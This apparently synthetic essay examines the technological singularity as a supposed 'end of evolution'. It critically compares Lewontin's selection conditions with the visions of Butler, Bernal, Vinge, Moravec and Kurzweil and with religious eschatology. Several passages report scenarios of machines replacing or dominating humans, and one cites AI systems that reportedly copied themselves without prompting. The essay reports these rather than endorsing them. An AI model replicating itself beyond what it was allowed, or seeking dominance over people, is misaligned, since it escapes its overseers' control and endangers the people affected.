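# The Technological Singularity as the End of Evolution, and Rival Accounts of the Technological Future

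## What evolution is and what it would mean for it to end

The technological singularity is a supposed period in which technology changes so fast, or minds so far beyond ours appear, that human affairs as we know them end. Some writers see it as the outcome of a much longer history. They say evolution produced cells, then brains, then technology, and will soon produce machines, or humans merged with machines, that replace biology as the leading form of intelligence. Critics reply that nothing in evolution ends at such a point. Some expect a slower process in which humans and their tools go on shaping each other.

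The dispute matters in practice because people who run AI companies now say the singularity is already happening. Van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said it had arrived. Two South African experts agreed on how to test that claim but disagreed on the result. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. If evolution was always heading there, laws and company decisions can at most change the date. Otherwise, the outcome depends on what people choose to build, and they are responsible for it.

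### How natural selection works

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population differ (variation). Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproduction). Offspring resemble their parents in those traits (heredity). While all three hold, the make-up of the population changes from one generation to the next, and this change is natural selection.

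One of Lewontin's examples is two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. Suppose a flask holds 100 cells of each, and one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30.

| Time | Fast strain | Slow strain | Fast strain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 hour | 800 | 400 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 6,400 | 1,600 | 80% |
| 3 hours | 51,200 | 6,400 | 89% |

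After *t* hours the fast strain's share is 1/(1 + 2^−t), which climbs towards 100%. This happens without any cell dying or running short of food, so natural selection does not require a struggle over scarce resources. It does require all three conditions. If every cell divided every 20 minutes, the shares would stay at 50%. If each new cell took its speed at random instead of from its parent, the mixture would settle at a fixed ratio.

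Every cell in the flask, fast or slow, leaves exactly two daughters, so a definition based only on offspring per individual would not distinguish the strains. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) uses a case of this kind to show that the usual textbook summaries are simplifications because they leave out time. Something that copies itself sooner has an advantage even if it makes no more copies than its rivals.

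Populations also change through genetic drift and mutation. Genetic drift is change by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* compares it to drawing coloured balls blindfold from an urn, where a small handful may well hold the colours in different proportions from the urn. Mutation changes the hereditary material and so supplies new variants. Biologists have traditionally counted any change in a population's genetic composition as evolution, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* notes that this definition has critics. On the traditional definition, evolution would continue even if natural selection stopped.

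The three conditions do not refer to genes or cells. Lewontin pointed out that they specify no mechanism of inheritance, so a population would evolve just as well if its members passed on their traits through culture. He also described test-tube experiments, with no organisms present, in which Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes, so the mutant's share of the RNA grew.

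Biologists and philosophers use the term "Darwinian population" for any set of things that vary, reproduce and pass on their differences, whatever the things are made of. Godfrey-Smith adds two clarifications that matter for machines. The variation need not be random, so deliberate improvements can count, and in principle either nature or a human breeder can do the selecting. But Lewontin complained in the same article that biologists had a great deal of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism and almost no direct evidence for it. A population that meets the conditions can undergo selection, but only observation can establish how much selection occurs.

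### Three versions of the singularity

Writers who argue about the singularity often have different events in mind. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a modest claim and a strong one.

The school of accelerating change starts from the observation that technology helps people make more technology, so the pace of change rises. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when future inventions will arrive. An exponential quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period and never becomes infinite. Accordingly, Ray Kurzweil (2005) concedes in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, that growth rates at his singularity will "still be finite", however fast the growth appears.

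Other writers expect an intelligence explosion, in which minds create technology that creates better minds, which then create better technology. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, a single initial improvement would yield ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process would die out. If it were 1.1, each round would be larger than the last until some physical limit intervened.

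The remaining school, which Yudkowsky associates with the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, treats the singularity as a horizon past which prediction fails. It claims, at its most modest, that smarter-than-human minds would make the future different in kind from the past. The stronger version holds that nobody can foresee anything about that future, because only an equal mind could predict such a mind. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves only an equally good player could anticipate. The example does not fully support the stronger version, because a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict with some confidence that it will win.

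According to Yudkowsky, the strong claims conflict, although the modest ones support one another. A forecaster who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, assumes that we can predict what happens after they arrive, which the horizon school denies, and that progress will keep a steady pace, which the explosion school denies. Evidence for one strong claim can therefore count against another.

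Public discussion still mixes the different versions of the Singularity. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, quotes Vinge on a point where "our models must be discarded", then tells an audience of economists to expect faster science, great wealth and possibly great danger. His evidence is that AI has helped solve mathematical problems, find drug candidates and operate laboratory equipment. This is relevant to the pace of research, but it gives no reason to think that prediction has failed, and Clark assumes that it has not when he makes his own forecasts.

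### Four meanings of "the end of evolution"

The phrase "the end of evolution" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that selection stops, that biology is no longer the main source of new complexity, that evolution reaches the goal it was heading for, or that we can no longer foresee what evolves. Different evidence bears on each of these claims.

Whether selection has stopped has to be settled by measurement. Godfrey-Smith quotes the biologist Mark Ridley, who lists reproduction as a separate condition for natural selection and holds that selection does not occur if any condition fails. For selection to end in a population, its members would have to be all alike, stop resembling their parents, reproduce equally well whatever traits they inherit, or not reproduce at all. The last possibility is closest to some imagined futures, in which ageless beings do not need descendants. Accidents would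 still remove the frailer beings and leave the sturdier ones. Godfrey-Smith is inclined to treat this kind of culling as a part of natural selection that is not sufficient on its own.

Anyone who makes this claim also has to say which population it concerns, since selection could stop among humans and continue among bacteria. Lewontin notes that a population can rest at an equilibrium that selection itself maintains, so a lack of visible change would not show that selection had stopped.

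The claim that biology is no longer the main source of new complexity is different, because on this view nothing stops, and the newest and most intricate things appear in technology instead. Kurzweil, for instance, describes technological evolution as a continuation of biological evolution. Testing the claim requires a measure of complexity and a decision about whose complexity counts, since the most complex forms may change while most life stays as it was. In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry (2015) thinks that by any sensible measure certain lineages have grown more complex over 3.5 billion years. He adds that one can still regard the Earth as a habitat dominated by prokaryotes, the group of simple cells that includes bacteria.

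Anyone who claims that evolution reaches its goal must first show that it has one. The three conditions don't supply a goal, because they concern only how existing variants fare against each other in their current surroundings. In Spiegelman's RNA experiment, for example, the resistant mutant had an advantage only when the hindering substance was present. Without it, the ordinary and resistant molecules both doubled every minute. A long rise in complexity doesn't prove that evolution has a direction either. Szathmáry mentions the possible null hypothesis that nothing can live below a minimum complexity, so a lineage changing at random would tend on average to become more complex. A writer who believes in a goal has to argue for it on other grounds, such as metaphysics or religion.

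Finally, the failure of foresight concerns observers, since evolution could continue at full speed while humans lost the ability to guess what it would produce next. Kurzweil says that history would appear to rupture from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity", which leaves open how things would look to anyone else.

Refuting one of these claims can leave another intact, as a recent warning about AI illustrates. In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry published a paper on evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that can copy themselves with heritable variation and so undergo selection. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they think such systems may soon meet every criterion for Darwinian evolution. If they are right, selection would continue in software as well as in cells, and the claim that selection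 is over would be false. Yet Szathmáry also warns that evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans". The refutation would therefore not undermine the claim that biology is losing its leading place, and might even support it.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has objected that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close such systems are. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they point to AI systems that have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, but grant that this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution. The forecast is therefore uncertain, but the logical point requires only that the scenario be possible.

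Szathmáry calls what he fears a new "major transition", a technical term with a broad and a narrow definition. The broad definition covers rare changes in how living things store and pass on heritable information, as when the genetic code arose. The narrow definition, which West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) adopt in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, covers only changes in what counts as an individual, as when once-independent cells became parts of an animal.

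Neither definition implies that the older forms disappear. According to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, simpler and more complex levels of organisation coexist after a transition. Bacteria, for example, survived the appearance of animals. This is only partly reassuring, because a level of organisation can persist even if a particular species within it goes extinct.

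### Five questions for every account

Accounts of the technological future differ in so many respects that it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. What changes? It may be the material that carries inherited information, the kind of thing that reproduces, the speed of change or only our ability to predict it.
2. By what mechanism? Natural selection, deliberate design and machines that improve their own successors are different processes, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.
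3. What becomes of biological humans? They may merge with machines, live alongside them, come under their control or die out.
4. Is there a final state? Some accounts describe a condition in which history comes to rest, and others a process with no last stage. A writer who holds that prediction fails completely cannot consistently answer this question at all.
5. Does the author think the outcome good? Two people may expect the same event, one with hope and the other with dread. Evidence that it is coming does not decide between them.

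## The claim in the words of its proponents, from Butler to Kurzweil

The idea that machines will take over from humans is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* came out, the English writer Samuel Butler sent a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines*. Later writers, up to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, added dates, mechanisms and the name "singularity". These writers disagree about what will end, and none predicts that natural selection will stop everywhere.

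### Butler, Bernal and von Neumann

Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had followed the animals, as the animals had followed the plants. He traced their descent from the lever and suggested that watches, which had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, might one day drive clocks to extinction. He wrote that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. This resembles breeding, since people keep and copy the machines that serve them well.

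In Butler's letter, humans lose their "supremacy" but live on as domestic animals, probably better off than in their "present wild state". The machines treat people kindly because they need people to feed them, repair them and build more of them. The argument depends on that need, and Butler wavers on it. He writes that people will always control the breeding of machines, but soon afterwards allows that machines may develop reproductive organs of their own, because people would like them to. He closes by demanding the destruction of every machine. The tone is mocking, so it is risky to treat any of this as a forecast. Still, Butler distinguishes losing supremacy from dying out, which later writers often treat as the same thing.

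The physicist J. D. Bernal (1929), in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, expected humans to change themselves. He argued that evolution works so slowly that the human body hardly changes compared with people's growing control over their surroundings. He thought evolution was only nature's way of keeping organisms in balance with a changing environment, and that the more direct way of intelligence was "bound to supersede" it. The process began when an ape-like ancestor picked up a stone, and continued with clothes and spectacles. The decisive step would be to put such foreign objects inside living tissue. Bernal imagined people living in an ordinary body for 60 to 120 years, as a kind of larva, before surgeons moved their brains into rigid cylinders with artificial organs and senses. Electrical links between brains would later join several people into one compound mind.

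Bernal came closer than the other writers to saying that selection will stop. Even the artificial life he foresaw would serve human purposes, and people would let it evolve freely only as an experiment. But he still gave selection a role. He thought life in space would cause "perfectly normal, unassisted, evolutionary changes" in human beings. He also wrote that if changed and unchanged people could not share one world, the changed ones would reduce the numbers of the rest by "the old mechanism of extinction". If the changed people moved into space instead, they might leave the Earth to the old humanity as a "human zoo", run so well that nobody inside noticed it was one.

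Bernal gave this scheme "about an even chance" of happening. His main biological argument was that evolution rarely transforms a whole form of life into another, since more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. He called normal man "an evolutionary dead end", but he thought mechanical man continued evolution's true tradition. His claim is therefore about one lineage, in which deliberate design replaces selection as the main cause of change.

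The word "singularity" comes from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann that we know only from his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. In 1958 Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. The remark does not mention evolution or thinking machines. When Kurzweil quotes it in *The Six Epochs*, he drops the words about how people live and takes von Neumann to mean that progress is exponential. Ulam's wording supports only acceleration, which need not be exponential.

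### Vinge and the end of the human era

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and that soon afterward "the human era will be ended". He noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge thought that progress without superhuman minds would lead to a glut of technical riches, not a singularity.

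Vinge described four ways such minds might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. A large network might "wake up" together with its users. The link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the pair counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his date largely on that trend. A critic had told him that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing "within thirty years" for thirty years. He therefore gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

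Vinge compared the coming change with the rise of human life on Earth, arguing from speed. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because the only way to find out whether something succeeds is to try it in the world. Humans can try things in their heads and discard the bad options, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. He concluded that changes people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century.

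Suppose only one of a hundred ways to cross a river is safe. A species may find it over generations, as the animals that try the others drown. A person who understands currents can rule out most of the crossings in an afternoon, and a fast computer could do so in a moment by simulating them. But a simulation can reveal only the dangers that its model includes. If nobody knows about the hidden rocks, someone still has to try the crossing, and a faster computer does not shorten that trial. Vinge's conclusion therefore requires machines to have accurate models of the world as well as speed.

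The argument implies that selection will lose its importance as a way of solving problems, but it does not require selection to stop. Vinge placed the new era in a "larger tradition of change and cooperation" that perhaps began before biological life. He also drew on the biologist Lynn Margulis, who held that mutually beneficial partnership was the great driving force in evolution.

Technological progress is the only thing that stops in Vinge's essay, and it stops only if the singularity does *not* happen. He reported that some researchers thought single neurons might compute far more than most people believed. If so, the hardware of the time might fall short of a brain by a factor of ten billion. Engineers would then be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and performance would level off in the early 2000s. Vinge wrote that people would probably see the result as a golden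 age, but that it would also be "an end of progress".

Vinge thought that if the singularity is possible at all, it is inevitable. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which forbids it lets someone else get there first. This argument depends on competition but does not require natural selection in Lewontin's sense, because states can imitate a successful rival without leaving descendants. It also assumes that rivals cannot reach and enforce an agreement, which is a claim about politics. Vinge did think people had some choice about the form the singularity would take. He compared humanity to someone starting an avalanche, who can choose the first push but may not know which push is right.

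Vinge was gloomier about the fate of humans than his subtitle, *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, might suggest. He considered physical extinction possible and perhaps not the most frightening outcome, since superhuman minds might keep human-like ones as components for routine work. His best hope was that humans would "become their own successors". Even then, a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing or start to repeat itself. Vinge doubted that, once it had grown enough, it would have much fellow-feeling with the person it used to be.

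Vinge also wrote that the singularity would be a point where "our models must be discarded", the phrase that Clark quoted to the International Monetary Fund. Yet he did not think prediction would fail completely, since he made forecasts about superhuman minds. He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind of a different quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would still not arrive at a human insight. He predicted that strongly superhuman beings would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves.

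### Moravec and the genetic takeover

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a more specifically evolutionary claim in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He foresaw a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He took the mechanism from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that life began with one carrier of heredity and later switched to another, a change he called a genetic takeover.

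In Cairns-Smith's theory, the first hereditary material was clay. Clay crystals contain small defects, and a crystal that grows and breaks apart might pass its pattern of defects on to the pieces. Some patterns would help a crystal grow or stay in place, so selection could act on them. Organic molecules clinging to the clay might then have helped it multiply, and some of those molecules, such as RNA, eventually became able to copy themselves. *The Origin of Life* describes a stage in such takeovers when one organism contains two kinds of heritable material. Since RNA stores information far more efficiently, the clay became unnecessary. Cairns-Smith compared the clay to the scaffolding that builders need for a stone arch and remove once the arch can stand.

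Moravec compared human genes to the clay. People inherit information both through their DNA and through a growing body of culture stored in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needs living humans to maintain it, but machines do more of that work every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, Moravec wrote, "the new genetic takeover will be complete", and DNA will be "out of a job". In *The Blind Watchmaker*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins had already imagined a new takeover led by computers.

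Moravec's historical precedent is weak. Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of passages about the clay theory, includes its rejection by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They agreed that clay crystals multiply, but found no convincing demonstration that the crystals pass on their defects, and without heredity selection has nothing to build on. The physicist Paul Davies thought the principle of genetic takeover was sound even if the clay theory was wrong. He may well be right, but if clay was never hereditary, Moravec cannot use its replacement as an example of a completed takeover, and has to argue from what machines can do.

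A genetic takeover also presupposes that evolution continues, because the new carrier replaces the old one by outcompeting it. Moravec himself wrote that DNA would have "lost the evolutionary race". But in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) also wrote that culture would "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots", because intelligent machines would design their own successors.

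The two statements are compatible if "Darwinian" refers to blind variation in DNA. Moravec used "evolution" for a wider class of processes, and called learning "a faster kind of evolution". His robots also face selection of a sort. He warned that a household robot that adapts too slowly could "lose the battle for economic survival" to a rival manufacturer's product. Buyers do the selecting, much as people did in Butler's letter. Moravec therefore predicted an end to DNA's leading role, and with it to dependence on chance variation, but not to competition between variants.

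Moravec also calculated when machines would match the brain. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, which sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second. A computer needed at least 100 instructions to work out each signal, so the retina did the work of a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. Moravec chose to multiply by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave ten trillion instructions per second, about a million times the power of a desktop computer in 1989. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a personal computer would match the brain in forty years, around 2029.

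The multiplier of 10,000 is little better than a guess, but at that rate of improvement the date barely depends on it. If matching the brain took ten times as much computing, the date would be less than seven years later. The larger uncertainties are whether the trend would last and whether anyone could write the software.

Moravec hoped that some humans would join the machines. *After Life* describes an operation in which a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation. The patient can press a button to compare each simulated layer with the original before the surgeon removes the tissue. In a 1995 magazine interview, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, Moravec said that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children does. But children are human, so the species can survive even though each generation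 dies.

*No Loyalty to DNA*, Brad Leithauser's review of *Mind Children*, described Moravec's future as a branching of the tree of life into an organic and an inorganic empire, rather than as a replacement. Organic life would survive a branching, which is hard to reconcile with Moravec's image of a human race swept away by the tide of culture. History continues in both versions. *After Life* ends with a civilisation that spreads from the Sun and may turn the whole universe into one thinking entity, which Moravec called "a prelude to even greater things".

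### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec relied on a trend in computing, but Kurzweil (2001) proposes a general law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argues that an evolutionary process involves feedback, using the most capable methods from one stage to create the next, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. As a result, he says, the speed, efficiency and overall power of the process grow exponentially. A process that works well also attracts more money and effort, which raises the exponential rate itself. Any particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, and then a new method takes over and growth continues. He counts biology and technology as two such processes, the second growing out of the first.

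The reasoning supports acceleration but does not establish that growth is exponential. If the power of a technology, *P*, grows at a rate proportional to *P* itself, the growth is exponential. If doubling *P* raises the rate by only about 40 per cent, so that the rate is proportional to the square root of *P*, then *P* grows roughly as the square of time, which is much slower in the long run. If doubling *P* quadruples the rate, *P* reaches infinity at a finite date. All three cases involve positive feedback, so only measurements can show which of them, if any, describes technology.

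Kurzweil thinks that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He infers that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows if each whole decade is counted at the speed reached by its end. Ten years at double speed, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times add up to 20,460 years. If the speed rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. His conclusion depends much less on this difference than on whether there is a single "rate of progress" that can double, when the technologies in question range from fire to the World Wide Web.

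### The six epochs

In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil fits this law into a history of the universe told in stages. He says evolution creates a way of processing information, then uses it to bring about the next stage, a mechanism he calls "indirection."

The first epoch is physics and chemistry. A few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang, atoms formed, and their structure held information. Atoms then joined into molecules. Carbon can bond in four directions, which made especially complicated molecules possible.

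In the second epoch, that of biology, carbon compounds began to copy themselves. Living things later acquired DNA, a precise digital record of what earlier generations had, in effect, tried out.

The third epoch, that of brains, began when DNA guided the growth of animals with nervous systems. Information now also took the form of patterns of activity among nerve cells. The earliest animals with brains could do little more than recognise patterns, but humans could eventually build abstract models of the world and imagine changing it.

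Imagination and a thumb that can grip produced the fourth epoch, technology. Simple tools led to automatic machines and then to computers, which store information in hardware and software. Kurzweil illustrates the change of pace by comparing brains with computers. The most advanced mammals gained about a cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, while the capacity of computers was doubling roughly every year. He grants that intelligence depends on more than brain size or computer capacity.

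In Kurzweil's fifth epoch, technology merges with human intelligence. He expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to work alongside its neurons. The biological part of a person's intelligence would stay roughly fixed while the artificial part at least doubled every year, so it would come to dominate. He expects the artificial part to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of the century.

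In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, "the universe wakes up" as intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to compute as efficiently as physics allows.

"Indirection" describes a real dependence between these stages. Animals needed genes to grow brains, and engineers needed brains to design computers. But a later stage can depend on an earlier one without following inevitably from it. Most living things have DNA but no brain, and most species with brains have never built a machine. Kurzweil traces only the path that led to computers, which makes each step look, in hindsight, like preparation for the next.

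Kurzweil defines evolution as "a process of creating patterns of increasing order". By that definition, the formation of atoms counts as evolution, although atoms do not reproduce. So when he calls the singularity "the next step in evolution", he is not making a claim about natural selection. Evolution in his sense could continue after selection had stopped, as long as order kept increasing.

Kurzweil's chronology also rules out reading the singularity as the point where evolution stops, because the singularity begins in the fifth epoch and spreads through the universe in the sixth. He makes two other claims about an end. He claims that biology loses its leading place and that evolution has a goal, since he calls the waking of the universe "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". Evidence that technology is accelerating bears on the first claim but gives little support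 to the second, because a process can speed up without heading toward a goal.

The law of accelerating returns ends in Kurzweil's sixth epoch. He writes that it will hold until intelligence comes close to "saturating" the matter and energy in our part of the universe, and that growth will then depend on spreading outwards. If nothing travels faster than light, the volume that a civilisation can reach grows at most as the cube of time, which eventually falls behind any exponential. Kurzweil hopes that future minds will find a way round the speed of light, but he describes the idea as highly speculative. If they don't, his own account implies that exponential growth will give way to slower growth.

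Kurzweil insists that his forecast "does not imply the end of biological intelligence", even if biology is "thrown from its perch of evolutionary superiority". He expects superhuman minds to look after unenhanced people, using only a trivial part of their abilities. In an imaginary conversation at the end of the chapter, a woman from 2004 worries that the machines will want her matter and energy for computing. Kurzweil's character answers that the whole biosphere holds less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so preserving it is worth the small sacrifice. He compares this with efforts to save the rain forest, and she replies that those are not going well. His figure shows that protecting humans would take few resources, but his claim that the machines would choose to do it rests on his expectation that they will respect their origins.

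Kurzweil also says that civilisation will "remain human", but this depends partly on his redefining the word. He defines being human as having the urge to reach beyond our limits, so a machine with that urge is human too. Moravec could describe the same machines as humanity's usurpers, so the two men disagree more about what to call the outcome than about what will happen.

### Kurzweil's dates

In 2005 Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, which would mean that their intelligence was indistinguishable from a human's. He usually gives the year as 2029. He chose 2045 for the singularity. He kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

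An exponential curve is not enough to support Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. The "knee of the curve" he often refers to, where growth seems to turn from gentle to explosive, depends on the scale of the graph. A mathematical singularity occurs at a definite point. Kurzweil's example is the function 1/*x*, which rises without limit as *x* approaches zero and breaks down there. His own curves, as he admits, stay finite in every year, so they have no such point.

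To get a date, Kurzweil has to choose a level of machine intelligence at which change would look like a rupture to people without enhancements. A different level would give a different year from the same data. The 2029 forecast is easier to check because it concerns how a machine performs compared with a person. If it comes true, machines will have matched humans by that test, but this would not show that the two will merge by 2045.

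## Comparing the texts with religious accounts of the end of history

Kurzweil's history ends with the universe waking up, which he calls its ultimate destiny. Jewish and Christian writers described a final transformation of the world two thousand years earlier, and scholars of religion have compared their texts with his. Such doctrines belong to eschatology, the study of how history ends and what happens to the people who live through it. An apocalypse, in the strict sense, is a text that reveals such an ending, as the Book of Revelation does. If forecasts of the singularity repeat an old religious story, a reader may reasonably ask how much they are based on evidence.

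### Geraci's comparison

Scholars usually begin by listing the features of an eschatology and then look for each one in a secular text. Robert Geraci (2008), a professor of religious studies, identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses in *Apocalyptic AI*. People feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books about robotics. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compares the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with works such as 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch and the letters of Paul.

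| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget and die |
| What ends it | God, very soon | Technology, within decades |
| Why it is certain | God has planned it | Progress is inevitable |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of thinking machines |
| The new body | Glorified and angelic | A machine that runs a copy of the mind |
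| The dead | God raises them | Powerful computers simulate them |

The order of events is also similar. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) point out that Revelation has two stages, a thousand-year reign of Jesus on Earth and then a new creation. They see the same pattern in the belief that technology will first make the Earth a paradise and later eliminate biological life. This pattern fits Moravec's predictions better than Kurzweil's, since Kurzweil expects biological humans to survive under the machines' protection.

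The technological accounts also differ from the religious ones on who enters the new world. Revelation separates the righteous from the wicked, but a brain scanner could copy either equally well. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil includes a last judgement, which is central to the ancient texts because it puts right the suffering of good people.

For his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of Second Life, an online virtual world. There he met transhumanists, who hold that humans may and should use technology to overcome their biological limits. One of them, Giulio Prisco (2010), writes in *Book Review* that Geraci attended a seminar on transhumanism and religion in 2007 and many similar events over the next two years. Prisco accepts that transhumanism is a religion, and says he thought so when he first joined a transhumanist mailing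 list in the late 1990s. He rejects only Geraci's claim that transhumanists set mind against body. Prisco thinks that bodies and brains are good machines and that engineers will eventually build better ones.

Geraci argues that the Western vision of AI results from the wide influence of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief, and he offers Japan as a contrast. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in made objects as well as in trees and rivers. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The comparison suggests that religion affects how people respond to robots, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways. People may also want to escape death even if they never learned that wish from the Book of Revelation. To show that one idea came from another, a historian needs evidence of contact between the people who held them.

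### Teilhard's Omega Point

Such evidence exists for Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who tried to unite evolution with Christian eschatology in *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, after his death. In a review of the same title, the biologist Peter Medawar (1961) reconstructed Teilhard's argument before attacking it. The argument runs roughly as follows.

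1. Evolution is the basic process of the whole universe, and every theory must conform to it.
2. Evolution never produces anything wholly new. Whatever appears late must have existed earlier in some rudimentary form, so even molecules have a trace of consciousness.
3. Energy has two forms. "Tangential" energy is the kind that physicists measure. "Radial" energy is spiritual, and it increases as matter becomes more complex.
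4. Evolution is therefore a rise of consciousness. Its main line leads through animals with ever better brains to humans, whose shared thought forms a new layer around the Earth, the "noosphere".
5. The rise must culminate in a supreme consciousness, Omega. It gathers up individual minds without dissolving them, because love joins them centre to centre.

Teilhard believed that Omega already exists and that souls add to it as people die. In one place he wrote of "God-Omega". *The Significance of Teilhard de Chardin*, by a Catholic reviewer, explains that for Teilhard, evolution reaches its final stage only when the whole human race acknowledges Christ together.

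Medawar's main charge was that Teilhard cheated with words. Teilhard presented the book as a scientific treatise, yet he used "energy", "force" and "dimension" as metaphors while relying on their scientific authority. Medawar allowed that evolution often increases order. He accepted that a fertilised human egg carries richer instructions than a bacterium, and that "radial energy" might be a name for that information. But he objected that the amount of information does not measure consciousness. He also found no scientific evidence that evolution has a main line, and joked that every line evolves towards a better brain "except only in those in which it does not occur". Teilhard obtained his main line by concentrating on primates and setting aside plants, which have no nervous system.

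Medawar spends much of the review ridiculing Teilhard's prose, and he thought that stating the argument was enough to expose its flaws. Steps 2 and 5 deserve a fuller answer. A single water molecule is not wet even in a rudimentary way, but many together make a wet liquid, so new properties can appear when parts combine. Even if consciousness has risen for 500 million years, it need not reach a summit. It could keep rising, level off or fall.

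Teilhard's influence on later writers can be partly traced. According to the Oxford Martin School, he suggested in 1949 that a global network of machines would one day allow human minds to merge, and transhumanists have acknowledged him as a forerunner. The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) recounts in *Transhumanism* that Julian Huxley, the biologist who introduced Teilhard's book to English readers, also coined the word "transhumanism". Huxley began his 1957 essay of that name by claiming that the universe was "becoming conscious of itself". Kurzweil's idea of a universe that wakes up closely resembles this, although Huxley was an atheist who wrote of spiritual development and did not mention computers.

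### Tipler's physics and Kurzweil's God

The physicist Frank Tipler borrowed Teilhard's term and tried to derive the Omega Point from the laws of physics. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) he assumed that the universe will one day stop expanding and collapse. Life, by then running on computers, would have spread through all of space and would steer the collapse so that space shrank faster in some directions than in others. This would create temperature differences to power the computers. The available power would grow without limit as the end approached, and so would the speed of computing.

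Infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time if they get shorter quickly enough. A computer that takes half a second over its first step, a quarter of a second over the next, an eighth over the one after that, and so on, completes them all within one second. Minds inside Tipler's computers would therefore experience endless time, although the universe had only a finite time left. With unlimited computing power, they could simulate every human being who had ever lived, in every detail. Tipler held that these simulations would be the dead themselves, raised to life, and he identified the Omega Point with God.

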